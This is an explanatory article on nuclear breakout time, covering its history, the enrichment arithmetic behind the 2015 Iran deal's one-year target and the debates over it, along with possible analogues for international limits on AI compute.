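# Breakout time: from the Iran nuclear deal to limits on AI computing power

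## Uranium, chips and the idea of warning time

Breakout time is how long a country would need, after deciding to break an agreement, to obtain what the agreement forbids. The best-known example is the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany. The deal let Iran keep plants that can make material for a bomb, but it capped the machines and the uranium so that Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one weapon. In 2025 and 2026, writers on international AI agreements began looking for an equivalent for computer chips and AI models, though they disagree about what the forbidden item should be.

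An agreement built around breakout time leaves a party with much of what it would need, but ensures that finishing would take a known length of time. The treaty on chemical weapons, by contrast, is a plain ban that obliges its members to destroy their stocks. Iran already had the scientific and industrial capacity to build a bomb, so nobody could make breakout impossible. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* describes the realistic aim as making breakout a harder and less attractive choice.

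The approach depends on breakout time being longer than the time other countries need to detect a violation, agree on a response, and make it effective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country is twelve months from a bomb, and that its neighbours take two weeks to detect the violation, four months to agree on a response, and three months to make it effective. They finish with four and a half months to spare. If the breakout time were six months, the same response would come a month and a half too late.

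The response window is the part of the breakout time in which others can still detect the breakout, decide what to do and act effectively. It closes before the breakout time ends. If the only effective response takes three months, a warning in month ten of a twelve-month breakout comes too late. Treaty drafters can lengthen the breakout time by capping stocks and equipment, but they have much less control over how quickly a government decides to respond. Michael Eisenstadt of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy reported in *Deterring an Iranian Nuclear Breakout* (2015) that the United States considered a year enough to organise a diplomatic or military response.

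### Uranium

Uranium from a mine is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of the atom with a particular weight) that fissions easily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which does not fission easily. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need fuel with a share of 3 to 5%, and weapon designers want about 90%.

Uranium is usually enriched in gas centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin a uranium gas at very high speed. The heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, leaving the gas near the middle very slightly richer in uranium-235. Because each pass adds so little, a plant links hundreds or thousands of centrifuges in a chain. This complicates arms control, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can go on to make bomb material. A stock of reactor-grade uranium gives it a long head start, since much of the work of enrichment comes early.

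Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that checks civilian nuclear programmes, keep count of the material. They compare a plant's records with its reports, take samples, attach seals and run cameras. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* puts the line between low and high enrichment at 20% uranium-235. The agency treats uranium above that line as "direct use" material, meaning that a state could make a nuclear explosive from it without enriching it further.

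The IAEA also defines a "significant quantity", which is roughly enough material that inspectors can no longer rule out one bomb being made. It is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium, the other bomb material, which forms inside reactors. These figures allow for losses in processing, so they are larger than the minimum a bomb needs. Anyone who knows a country's stock and machines can then calculate how long it would take to reach that quantity.

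### Chips

In AI, the scarce equipment is the chip. Developers train leading models mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for computer graphics. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres, large halls of networked computers that use a lot of power. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models, although in the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) the word also covers the hardware, software and buildings behind it.

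Computing work is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, while FLOP per second is the rate at which a chip performs them. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total compute used to train a model to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's operations per second are then its speed. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to the same international report, as summarised by the law blog Inside Privacy in *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format common in training. One H100 would need about three thousand years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A hundred thousand of them would need about twelve days at perfect efficiency, which no real run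 reaches.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing power. This puts different chips on one scale, roughly as the significant quantity does for different bomb materials. There is less agreement on how to count FLOP than on how to count kilograms. Most estimates of training compute include only the final large run, while the European Union's AI Act adds up all the compute used to improve a model before release, including the compute used to generate artificial training data. Two parties could therefore agree to the same limit but mean different amounts of compute.

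Training a model produces its weights, the learned numbers that in effect are the model. Using the finished model to answer questions or do work is called inference. A single request takes far less compute than training did, but a popular model handles so many requests that inference can use several orders of magnitude more compute in total. A country that gave up training large new models would therefore still want a great many chips for inference, and the same chips can be used for training. Centrifuges pose a similar problem, because those kept for lawful enrichment can also produce material for a weapon.

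Other features of AI have no good counterpart in uranium. A model's weights are a file that a thief or an ally can copy without the owner losing it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so nobody can return them to a controlled stock. A developer can also start from an existing model, for example by distillation, training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". In this respect, permitted models are somewhat like partly enriched uranium.

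Algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method, also makes it possible to reach the same capability with less compute. Older estimates in the compute-thresholds article put this progress at the equivalent of doubling the training budget every nine months. Centrifuge designs improve too, but the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not halve every nine months.

### Warning time in nuclear policy

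The requirement for warning time is nearly as old as the atomic bomb. In January 1946 the US government asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, a senior public official, chaired the group, which included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. In March, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) listed six tests that any workable plan must pass. One was that danger signals "must flash early enough to leave time adequate" for other nations to respond, alone or together. This test expresses the inequality in words, without numbers. Historians usually call the document the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, whose committee received it.

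The consultants did not believe that inspection alone could provide such signals. They noted that one type of enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check individual people as well as instruments. They proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines, the enrichment plants and the more dangerous reactors. If only the authority could lawfully mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation, whatever its purpose. In terms of the inequality, their plan aimed to shorten the time to detect and the time to decide, since governments would have less to argue about.

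They also made an estimate much like a modern breakout time. Their plan allowed nations to run certain power reactors on "denatured" fuel, which is uranium-235 or plutonium mixed with another isotope that makes it unsuitable for bombs. A state that diverted the fuel from one such reactor would have to shut the reactor down, clean the fuel, remove the added isotope in a separation plant and build a weapons factory. Making a small number of weapons this way might take two or three years.

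Within weeks, in April, the State Department (1946) released a statement that seriously qualified the estimate. It came from twelve scientists and engineers linked to the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, including Oppenheimer. They agreed that building separation plants and using them to process enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years, but only some months if the plants already existed. They said others should not count on denaturing for even a year's delay unless they could be reasonably sure that no such plants existed. An estimate of breakout time therefore depends on knowing what a country already has.

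The other nations would also have responded to a warning differently from how Washington intended to respond to one about Iran. In the 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal report, the response included arming. Its last section described clear danger signals that would give the United States time to take over the facilities on its own soil and "to prepare for atomic warfare". A warning that leaves time to catch up with a violator may come far too late to stop one, so the breakout time an agreement needs depends on how its members intend to respond.

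The international authority was never created. The idea of warning time returned in the 1970s, when Congress worried about countries that wanted to separate plutonium from their reactors' spent fuel (reprocessing). The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 sets a test for American consent to reprocessing fuel that the United States has supplied. According to Eldon Greenberg's *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard* (2019), officials must give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would have timely warning of a diversion, well before the other state could turn the material into an explosive. Senator John Glenn, a principal sponsor, thought no part of the bill was more important for preventing proliferation than this test.

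It was disputed whether "timely warning" meant a number of weeks or a judgement about whom to trust. Leonard Weiss, a member of Glenn's staff, argued that the standard was essentially technical. The Reagan administration took a broader view in 1987, when it sent Congress an agreement that gave Japan advance consent for reprocessing. Its finding drew on Japan's industry and science, safeguards, and political and trade indicators. Greenberg, who opposes such advance consents, finds this reading hard to reconcile with the law, because Congress would have had no reason to name timely warning separately if it merely repeated the general assessment of risk. In January 1988 the General Accounting Office, the audit arm of Congress, found in *B-219816* (1988) that the executive branch's interpretation was legally permissible. A month later, by Greenberg's account, it judged the Japanese agreement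 inconsistent with the standard, partly because nobody could vouch for technical capabilities and political relations thirty years ahead. A Senate resolution to block the agreement failed by 53 votes to 30.

Breakout time is consistent with Weiss's view, because it measures what a state could do with what it has, not what it intends. The auditors' point about thirty years still applies, since a warning time that is adequate when an agreement is signed can shrink.

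The IAEA, for its part, has set itself a narrower task. Its inspectors aim at timely detection, and the time they allow themselves follows from conversion time, the time a state would need to turn a given material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The estimates assume that the state has its workshops ready and has already made and tested the other components. They leave out transport and final assembly. The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary sets these detection goals beside them, for states where the agency has not ruled out undeclared nuclear activity:

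| Material | Estimated conversion time | Detection goal in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as fresh, pure compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 3–12 months | 1 year |

In every row, the detection goal is at least as long as the longest estimated conversion time. An inspectorate that only just met its goal could discover the theft of bomb-grade metal after the thief had finished shaping it. Inspectors may find out sooner, and the risk of being found out is a deterrent. But detection on this schedule does not guarantee time to respond, which is why Greenberg insists that the agency's "timely detection" and the American "timely warning" are different things. It is also a reason to keep a state's material in the bottom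 row, where conversion takes longest.

### Open and secret violators

These estimates of breakout time all start from a counted stock of material and equipment. They fit a violator who openly misuses declared equipment, for example by expelling the inspectors and reconnecting the centrifuges. Eisenstadt expected that, under the monitoring planned for Iran, others would notice such an attempt within one to two weeks, leaving nearly all of the breakout time to decide on a response and act.

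A violator who works at secret sites can take as long as the work requires. Arms controllers call this route sneak-out, and US intelligence agencies judged it the more likely one for Iran. Here the time to detect matters far more than the other terms in the inequality, because detection may come when the work is nearly done, or not at all. Detection has come late in the past. The United States learned of the reactor that North Korea was building in Syria only in 2007, when it was close to completion, and of North Korea's own centrifuge plant at Yongbyon only in 2010, when the North Koreans showed it to visiting former US officials.

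Barnard and colleagues had been more hopeful. They thought a secret programme running from mine to bomb would be too vast to hide. They were picturing plants like the one at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which was enormous and used a great deal of electricity, though they cautioned that the size of such plants was "not a law of nature". That caution later proved right, because centrifuge halls are small and draw modest power. After inspectors found undeclared material and activities in some states, the IAEA began in 1993 to strengthen its checks on whether a state's declarations were complete as well as correct, and in 1997 it adopted a model agreement with wider powers.

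Controls on declared sites still hinder a secret programme. Iran would have to take uranium from its declared supply chain unless it built an entire secret one, which would be hard to hide. Eisenstadt thought inspectors would probably detect any major diversion. Secret AI projects face a similar problem if they need chips from factories and sellers that monitors watch.

An awkward intermediate case is undeclared production at a declared facility, which the IAEA lists among the things it must detect. Its example is an operator who secretly puts uranium into an inspected reactor, lets it turn into plutonium and removes it. The operator of a data centre permitted to run finished models could similarly train a new one in secret, on chips that the monitors had already counted.

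## How nuclear breakout time is calculated

For a uranium programme, the forbidden item is one significant quantity of bomb-grade uranium, which the state would make from its declared stocks with its declared centrifuges. This quantity contains 25 kg of uranium-235, which at 90% enrichment means 27.8 kg of uranium. Breakout time covers only the production of that much uranium as enriched gas, and leaves out the further months needed to make a weapon from it.

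Breakout time depends on how many centrifuges of each type the state can run and how much enrichment work each does in a year. It also depends on the amount and enrichment level of the uranium already in stock, how much uranium-235 the state is willing to leave in the waste, and how long it needs to rearrange its machines for higher enrichment. Inspectors report the machine counts and the stock. Estimating the rest involves judgement, and most of the public argument in 2015 was about those judgements.

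### Separative work

An enrichment plant takes in one stream of uranium, the feed, and splits it into a richer stream, the product, and a poorer one, the waste (enrichers call it "tails"). Separative work units (SWU) measure the effort this takes. The textbook calculation starts from a "value function":

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

Here x is the share of uranium-235 and ln is the natural logarithm. V is zero for a half-and-half mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the uranium gets purer in either one. The work is the value of everything that comes out, minus the value of what went in:

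SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f)

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are their shares of uranium-235. Enrichment conserves both total uranium and uranium-235, so F = P + W and F·f = P·p + W·w. Once the analyst has chosen w, these two equations determine the amounts of feed and waste.

A kilogram of 90% uranium has a value of only 1.76, compared with 4.87 for natural uranium. The separative work mainly raises the value of the waste. To make one kilogram of 90% uranium while leaving 0.3% uranium-235 in the waste, a plant has to process 218 kg of natural uranium and discard 217 kg, which is now slightly purer uranium-238. That takes 193 SWU, so a significant quantity takes about 5,360 SWU from natural uranium. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, rounds this to about 5,000 in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*.

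The plant's operator chooses the waste level, and the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* gives 0.3 to 0.4% as typical. At 0.4%, making the same product takes only about 4,730 SWU but uses a third more natural uranium. A state with plenty of uranium and few centrifuges would therefore choose a higher waste level.

### The deal's limits, worked through

The text of the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), limited enrichment at the Natanz plant to 5,060 IR-1s, Iran's first-generation centrifuge (The Iran Primer, *The Final Deal*). Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and hold no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium (Arms Control Association, *Understanding the JCPOA*). The 300 kg limit applied to the weight of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. About a third of that weight is fluorine, which leaves about 203 kg of uranium.

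An IR-1 does a little under one SWU a year. Arms Control Wonk (2013), a blog on nuclear policy, used 0.9. Analysts cited by the Washington Institute put the American government's figure at 0.9 to 1.0 and the Iranian government's at 0.66. At 0.9 SWU each, the permitted machines do 4,554 SWU a year.

The stock is too small for a whole significant quantity, so natural uranium has to supply the rest. With waste at 0.3%, the balance looks like this:

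| Material | Uranium (kg) | Uranium-235 | V(x) | Kilograms × V(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 27.8 | 90% | 1.758 | 49 |
| Waste | 4,575 | 0.3% | 5.771 | 26,401 |
| Feed from the stock | 203 | 3.67% | 3.028 | −614 |
| Feed of natural uranium | 4,400 | 0.711% | 4.869 | −21,421 |
| **Separative work** | | | | **4,415 SWU** |

Dividing 4,415 by 4,554 gives 0.97 of a year, or 11.6 months. Arms Control Wonk left out the time needed to adjust the machines, breakdowns and other losses, but noted that all of these would lengthen a breakout. Adding two weeks for adjustment brings the total to twelve months.

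Small changes in the inputs shift the result by a month or two. At 1.0 SWU per machine it is ten and a half months, and at the Iranian government's 0.66 it is nearly sixteen. At 0.9 SWU, but with 0.4% uranium-235 left in the waste, it is again about ten and a half months. Different inputs can also give the same result. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* also arrived at one year, but it took 0.79 SWU per machine from Iran's production records, assumed that a bomb's worth needs about 4,000 SWU, and ignored the 300 kg stock.

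### Enriched uranium as stored work

The 203 kg of uranium in the stock is only 4% of the feed by weight, but it saves about 940 SWU, roughly two and a half months of the permitted machines' output. Most of the work of enrichment is removing uranium-238, and most of the uranium-238 comes out early. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. That number falls to 26 at 3.67% enrichment, four at 20%, and less than one at 60%.

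The next table shows how much enrichment remains if the state already has enough uranium at a given level for one significant quantity. It assumes that the waste from 3.67% feed is as rich as natural uranium and that the waste from the two higher grades is still enriched to 3.67%, so the plant can reuse it. The times exclude any rearranging of centrifuges.

| Starting material | Work left | Share of the work already done | Time for 5,060 IR-1s |
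|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 5,360 SWU | none | 14 months |
| 3.67% | 1,460 SWU | 73% | just under 4 months |
| 20% | 290 SWU | 95% | about 3 weeks |
| 60% | 90 SWU | 98% | 1 week |

These shares depend somewhat on the waste level. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) puts 20% uranium at about 90% of the way to weapons grade, which matches the formula if the waste is 0.3% uranium-235. Iran Watch, a website run by the Wisconsin Project, found the same steep fall in the work needed for five weapons' worth of material, from 19,464 SWU starting with natural uranium to 5,987 with 5% uranium and 560 with 60%.

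JINSA (2022), a Washington think tank that opposed reviving the deal, estimated that Iran could break out of a restored version in six and a half months. Iran would spend 15 of those 26 weeks making more 3.67% uranium, and only a week and a half on the last step to 90%.

This is why the deal had to cap the stock as well as the machines. In July 2015 Iran had about 10,200 centrifuges enriching uranium and enough low-enriched gas for several significant quantities. The formula gives a breakout time of just under two months, close to the official estimate of two to three. If Iran had halved the number of machines and kept the gas, the time would still have been less than four months. If it had kept the machines running and given up all but 300 kg of the gas, the time would have been about six months, and making both cuts would have raised it to a year.

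A limit on enriched uranium is harder to keep than a limit on centrifuges, though, because a working plant keeps adding to the stock. In his testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, David Albright (2015) estimated that 5,000 IR-1s would make about 100 kg of 3.67% gas a month. At that rate, Iran would produce a third of its allowance every month and would have to dilute the surplus, sell it abroad or stop enriching. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) argued that Iran could begin a breakout by claiming a fault at the conversion plant or a delay in shipping, and be well over the limit before anybody was sure what was happening.

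By the formula, such delays shorten breakout time by about 25 days for each extra 100 kg of gas. Albright similarly estimated that a few hundred kilograms over the limit would shorten it by a few months or more, and that a stock above about 1,200 kg would bring it under six months. He wanted Congress to treat even small excesses as violations, since Iran could always avoid them by stopping its centrifuges.

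### Why published estimates differed

Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, argued in the *New York Times* in June 2015 that the deal would leave Iran about three months from a bomb's worth of uranium. He set out his reasoning in *Misleading Spin on Centrifuges*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center about a week before the negotiators finished. He accepted that the official assumptions lead to a breakout time of about a year, but he disputed those assumptions. He thought Iran would settle for less than a significant quantity (cutting the estimate from twelve months to six), use its near-20% uranium (six to four), and bring stored centrifuges back into service (four to three).

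The largest of these cuts concerns the IAEA's significant quantity, and the replies to it are persuasive. Graham Allison and Gary Samore, in the Belfer Center's *The Iran Op-Ed's Fatal Flaw*, answered that a country building its first bomb would need more material than an expert would. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* added that a government taking such a risk would want certainty. Kuperman was right that the IAEA never called its figure a minimum. But the significant quantity is useful mainly because everyone uses it, and even small departures from it make estimates harder to compare. For instance, Albright and Burkhard, in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, use 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium rather than 25 kg of uranium-235, which takes a tenth less enrichment work and shortens a year-long breakout by about five weeks.

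The point about near-20% uranium was arithmetically correct. Each kilogram of it holds about 38 SWU, eight times as much as a kilogram at 3.67%. Kuperman cited an estimate by Albright's institute that Iran had more than 200 kg in solid form, and that turning 16% of it back into gas would cut breakout time from twelve months to about eight. The formula gives a similar reduction.

Whether Iran could keep that material depended on the final text, which had not yet been written. Allison and Samore cited an assurance from the US energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, that Iran would have to dilute its stock or ship it out. The Brookings piece, whose author had worked on an earlier American factsheet about the talks, argued that the limit had to cover solid material too, because the new factsheet described reducing a stock of 10,000 kg and Iran had never had that much in gas form. The final text confirmed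 both readings by requiring Iran to make its near-20% oxide into fuel plates for a research reactor, send it abroad or dilute it. Albright thought this largely adequate, provided that 125 kg in scrap and waste left the country before sanctions were lifted.

Estimates also differed in the output they assumed for each centrifuge. Heinonen, writing before the terms were known, calculated that 6,500 IR-1s and 500 kg of gas would leave only seven to eight months. He rated each machine at one SWU a year, the performance of the latest model, though the average ranged from 0.75 upwards. Using the final limits instead of those he had read about in the press removes most of the difference from the official figure. Dividing his 5,000 SWU among 5,060 machines gives almost twelve months from natural uranium, or a little under ten with the permitted stock.

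Nobody outside Iran could be certain of an IR-1's true output. The Wisconsin Project noted that Iran might run extra machines between inspectors' visits, or deliberately run its machines slowly. The Brookings analysis argued that Iran had probably not held back much, since it had wanted to build a large stock quickly. According to a 2015 *New York Times* report cited by the Arms Control Association, the American government kept a set of IR-1s to test its assumptions.

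An estimate can also count centrifuge inefficiencies twice. The Institute for Science and International Security, which Albright heads, criticised one study for this. The study used a realistic output per centrifuge, then raised the work required from 6,000 to 10,000 SWU to account for the same inefficiencies. It also allowed at least six months for rearranging the centrifuges, which the institute called far too long. JINSA later allowed two weeks.

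The most serious challenge to the official one-year estimate came from the centrifuges in storage. The deal had Iran remove about 13,000 centrifuges from its plants and keep them under seal, including some 1,000 of a newer model, the IR-2m. Albright rated an IR-2m at about 4 SWU a year, so a thousand of them would nearly double the output of the permitted IR-1s. His average estimate was twelve to fourteen months, in line with the government's, if Iran ran about 6,000 IR-1s, held its uranium stock at the limit and reinstalled nothing. If Iran reinstalled two cascades a month (linked groups of about 170 centrifuges each), starting with the IR-2ms, his estimate fell to six or seven months. It fell to nine or ten months if Iran reinstalled only IR-1s.

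The worked example gives almost the same answers. Assuming each month's cascades start enriching the month after Iran installs them, the plant finishes its 4,415 SWU in just under seven months if Iran installs the IR-2ms first, and in a little over nine months without them.

Moniz had told the Senate that putting everything back would take two to three years. Albright pointed out that this implies a rate of two to three cascades a month, the same as or faster than his own estimate. To show how long 13,000 machines would take to install, the Brookings author cited Iran's record of about 5,000 in the year to November 2012 and 6,000 in the year after. That is also two and a half to three cascades a month, and a breakout would depend mostly on the first thousand machines. Allison and Samore replied that inspectors would catch Iran at once, but this does little to answer Kuperman, who was describing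 an open dash in which Iran expects to be seen.

The better objection is that the IR-2ms might not have worked on schedule. The Arms Control Association stressed that Iran had to remove and seal the pipework and pumps along with the centrifuges, so it could not simply plug them back in. Albright, in an assessment he called preliminary, read the text as leaving some of the feed and withdrawal equipment in place at Natanz, and he asked for clarification. Iran had never run its six IR-2m cascades there, although it had operated one at a nearby pilot plant for several years. Iranian officials encouraged the worry about a quick restart. According to the Belfer Center's *Iran's Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks*, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said in 2016 that Iran could restore its old enrichment capacity within 45 days.

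Albright wanted the IR-2ms dismantled in a way that would make them hard or impossible to redeploy. Kuperman wanted the old IR-1s destroyed as well. The Brookings author objected strongly to this because, without spares, Iran would insist on a factory to replace broken machines, and a lawful centrifuge factory would make it much harder for inspectors and intelligence agencies to detect an unlawful one.

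## Why the 2015 Iran deal aimed at one year

The arguments over centrifuge output and stored machines were about whether the deal's limits produced a breakout time of one year, not whether one year was the right target. The six powers could have insisted on two years or accepted nine months, and they said little in public about why they chose one year.

In November 2013 Iran accepted an interim agreement, the Joint Plan of Action, which froze the main parts of its nuclear programme while negotiators worked on a permanent deal. John Kerry, the US secretary of state, said the agreement would shrink Iran's stock of enriched uranium, lengthen the breakout time and give inspectors daily access to key plants, according to Just Security's *Secretary Kerry Remarks in Geneva* (2013). Even under those restrictions, Iran needed only two to three months to produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb,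 according to the Arms Control Association. The permanent deal had to raise that to at least twelve months and keep it there for at least ten years.

### Choosing the number

The one-year figure seems to have entered public debate as a guess about what Washington would accept. The Wisconsin Project's *What Does a One-Year Breakout Really Mean?* traces it to an interview that Gary Samore gave in early 2014, soon after leaving his post as White House coordinator on weapons of mass destruction. Samore thought Iran had no real need for any centrifuges, but he said "what we'd settle for, I think, is a year", in the version Gulf News published as *Weapons expert sees no chance of Iran success*.

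Others were willing to consider less than a year. Robert Einhorn, the State Department's special adviser on arms control until 2013, recommended a minimum of six to twelve months in *Preventing a Nuclear-Armed Iran* (2014). Senator Robert Menendez, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, put that range to Kerry in April 2014, in an exchange reproduced in Iran Watch's *Secretary of State John Kerry's Testimony* (2014). Kerry would not say he would accept it, but he called it "significantly more" than the two months Iran then needed. Menendez answered that so little warning did not justify giving up the sanctions. By October Kerry was speaking of a minimum of a year, and in February 2015 the British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called that minimum the powers' "key red line".

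In March 2015 a reporter asked a senior American official why the target was one year and not nine or fifteen months. PJ Media's *What's the Diplomatic Breakout Time for Stopping an Iranian Bomb?* (2015) quotes the exchange. The official first said "I actually would have to go back", because the decision was so old, and then cited very complicated calculations, using classified information, that government laboratories and outside experts with security clearances had checked.

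This did not really answer the question. Such models calculate how long a breakout would take under a given set of limits, but they cannot show how long governments need to respond, which is the only thing that could justify twelve months over nine. Another official described the models at a briefing the next day (Iran Watch, *Senior Administration Officials Discuss Iran Nuclear Talks*, 2015). Each of the six powers had its own model, kept its workings from the others, and used it to see how a given proposal would change breakout time. Their results were "remarkably similar".

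The one-year target was a political choice, and negotiators set the limits to meet it through calculation and bargaining. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Josh Earnest* (2015), Energy Secretary Moniz called the year an "absolute, unshakeable requirement" but said the numbers for uranium and centrifuges could change a little. If negotiators loosened one limit, they had to tighten another.

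Samore, for instance, had expected a one-year deal to leave Iran with a couple of thousand centrifuges. By the formula in the last section, 2,000 IR-1s with about 1,100 kg of low-enriched uranium gas would have roughly the same breakout time as the 5,060 IR-1s and 300 kg in the final deal. Iran ended up with more centrifuges and less uranium. Moniz remarked that Iranian officials liked to talk about their 5,000 spinning centrifuges but failed to mention the uranium stockpile.

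People who wanted no deal also used breakout time to try to prevent one. According to the Council for a Livable World, an arms-control group in Washington, American opponents cited it to demand so few centrifuges that Iran would probably refuse. Iranian hardliners pressed for more centrifuges than any American negotiator could accept.

### The limits

Moniz told reporters that the one-year breakout time came from the combination of the number of centrifuges, the size of the uranium stock and the enrichment level. The deal also confined enrichment to one site and added several kinds of monitoring. The table draws on the Arms Control Association and *Parsing the Iran Deal* (Perkovich, Hibbs and colleagues, 2015), a Carnegie Endowment analysis.

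| | Before the deal | Under the deal | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges installed | about 19,000 | 6,104, all IR-1s | 10 years |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | about 10,200 | 5,060 | 10 years, with total output frozen for 3 more |
| Highest enrichment level | 20% until the interim agreement | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | about 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Enrichment sites | Natanz and Fordow | Natanz | 15 years |
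| Monitoring of centrifuge production | | continuous | 20 years |
| Monitoring of uranium mines and mills | | continuous | 25 years |

The limits in the top four rows determine the breakout time. The remaining limits affect how well other countries could respond. For example, Iran secretly built the Fordow plant inside a mountain, where it would be hard to hit from the air. The deal let Iran keep about 1,040 centrifuges there but no uranium, so an open breakout would have to begin at Natanz.

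Monitoring shortens the time it takes to detect a breakout. Inspectors could visit the enrichment plants daily and measure the enrichment level in real time, and seals on the stored centrifuges would alert the IAEA if anyone tampered with them. The longer-lasting monitoring of factories and mines guarded against sneak-out.

### The year as a time budget

Officials repeatedly said the purpose of the year was to allow time to respond. Kerry said that it "gives us the opportunity to respond". Moniz wrote of "breathing room" in a newspaper article reported in the Washington Examiner's *Moniz* (2015). President Obama gave the fullest explanation in April 2015, in Iran Watch's *President Obama's NPR Interview on the Iran Nuclear Framework* (2015). He said that if Iran threw out the inspectors, broke the seals and went for a bomb, "we'd have over a year to respond".

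None of them published a schedule for that response, but the deal contains enough deadlines to draw one up. In the table below, the deadlines run one after another, which is the slowest case. The table starts with Eisenstadt's estimate that others would notice a breakout at a declared site within one to two weeks.

| Step | Days | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors or intelligence agencies notice something | 14 | 14 |
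| Iran and the IAEA argue over access to a site (14), the Joint Commission rules (7), Iran complies (3) | 24 | 38 |
| The Joint Commission considers the violation (15), then foreign ministers or an advisory board (15), then the Commission again (5) | 35 | 73 |
| The UN Security Council has its chance to keep sanctions lifted | 30 | 103 |
| Left over from a year | 262 | 365 |

The Joint Commission, which ran the deal, had eight members: the six powers, the European Union and Iran. Five votes were enough to order Iran to open a site, so the United States and the Europeans could outvote Russia, China and Iran together.

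A reporter asked Moniz how much of the year a dispute over access could use up. He answered that it was "a very short time compared to the year" and that, unlike some arrangements elsewhere, the process had a definite end. The 24 days are about 7% of the year.

If Iran openly raced for a bomb, sanctions would return sooner, after about 44 days. If it expelled inspectors from Natanz, for example, the powers would not have to settle a dispute over access first, and the Security Council resolution that endorsed the deal let any of them go straight to the Council.

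In 2014 Iran's breakout time was two to three months, so Iran could have finished enriching before the 103 days of the slow path were up. Going straight to the Council would have left between two and seven weeks before Iran could finish. With a breakout time of six months, the whole procedure would have ended with about eleven weeks to spare. The deadlines therefore explain why the powers needed a good deal more than three months. How much more they needed depends on what the governments meant to do once the sanctions were back.

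### Whether a year would have been enough

The year would work as intended only if others saw a violation quickly, governments accepted the evidence and agreed to act, and the action took effect before the year ran out. Two articles challenged these assumptions during the talks. Emily Landau, an Israeli arms-control scholar, published *12 Months Is Not Enough Time to Stop an Iranian Nuclear Breakout* in The National Interest in late 2014. In 2015 Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, wrote *The Iran Time Bomb* for the Washington Post with Olli Heinonen and the former State Department official Ray Takeyh.

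Quick detection is the easiest of the four to defend, at least for declared sites. In January 2014, before the deal added extra monitoring, the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, assessed that Iran could not divert declared uranium and make enough for a weapon without being discovered first. The critics did not really dispute this, but they doubted that Iran would ever do anything so obvious. Hayden and his co-authors expected cheating to be "always incremental and never egregious", and Landau pointed out that Iran had gone from a few hundred centrifuges to 19,000 this way. The historical record supports the critics, because open breakouts are very rare. The Council for a Livable World counted only one, by North Korea.

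A small violation does not start the twelve-month countdown, but it can shorten it. On the day of the violation, Iran would still be most of a year from a bomb. If its stockpile had gradually grown to 600 kg of gas, for example, it would have only about nine months left when the dispute began.

The argument about evidence is stronger. Hayden and his co-authors thought it could be months before American agencies trusted a report enough to take it to the president. The United States would then have to tell the IAEA without exposing its sources, and the IAEA would have to negotiate with Iran over access, which could take months more. If each of these delays lasted three months, half the year would be gone before the case reached the Security Council. Landau expected "interpretation wars" at each stage and already had an example. Late in 2014 a research institute reported that Iran had fed gas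 into an advanced centrifuge, the IR-5. Washington told Iran to stop. Iran replied that the tests were not a violation and that it would continue them whenever necessary.

The deal partly addressed this by limiting how long Iran could delay access, which an ordinary inspection agreement does not do. Moniz also disclosed that his department had tried to clean up test sites within 24 days and that the IAEA's sampling methods had still found uranium. Perkovich and colleagues accepted that uranium would be very hard to hide, but thought Iran might remove the traces of work that doesn't involve it, such as detonator tests.

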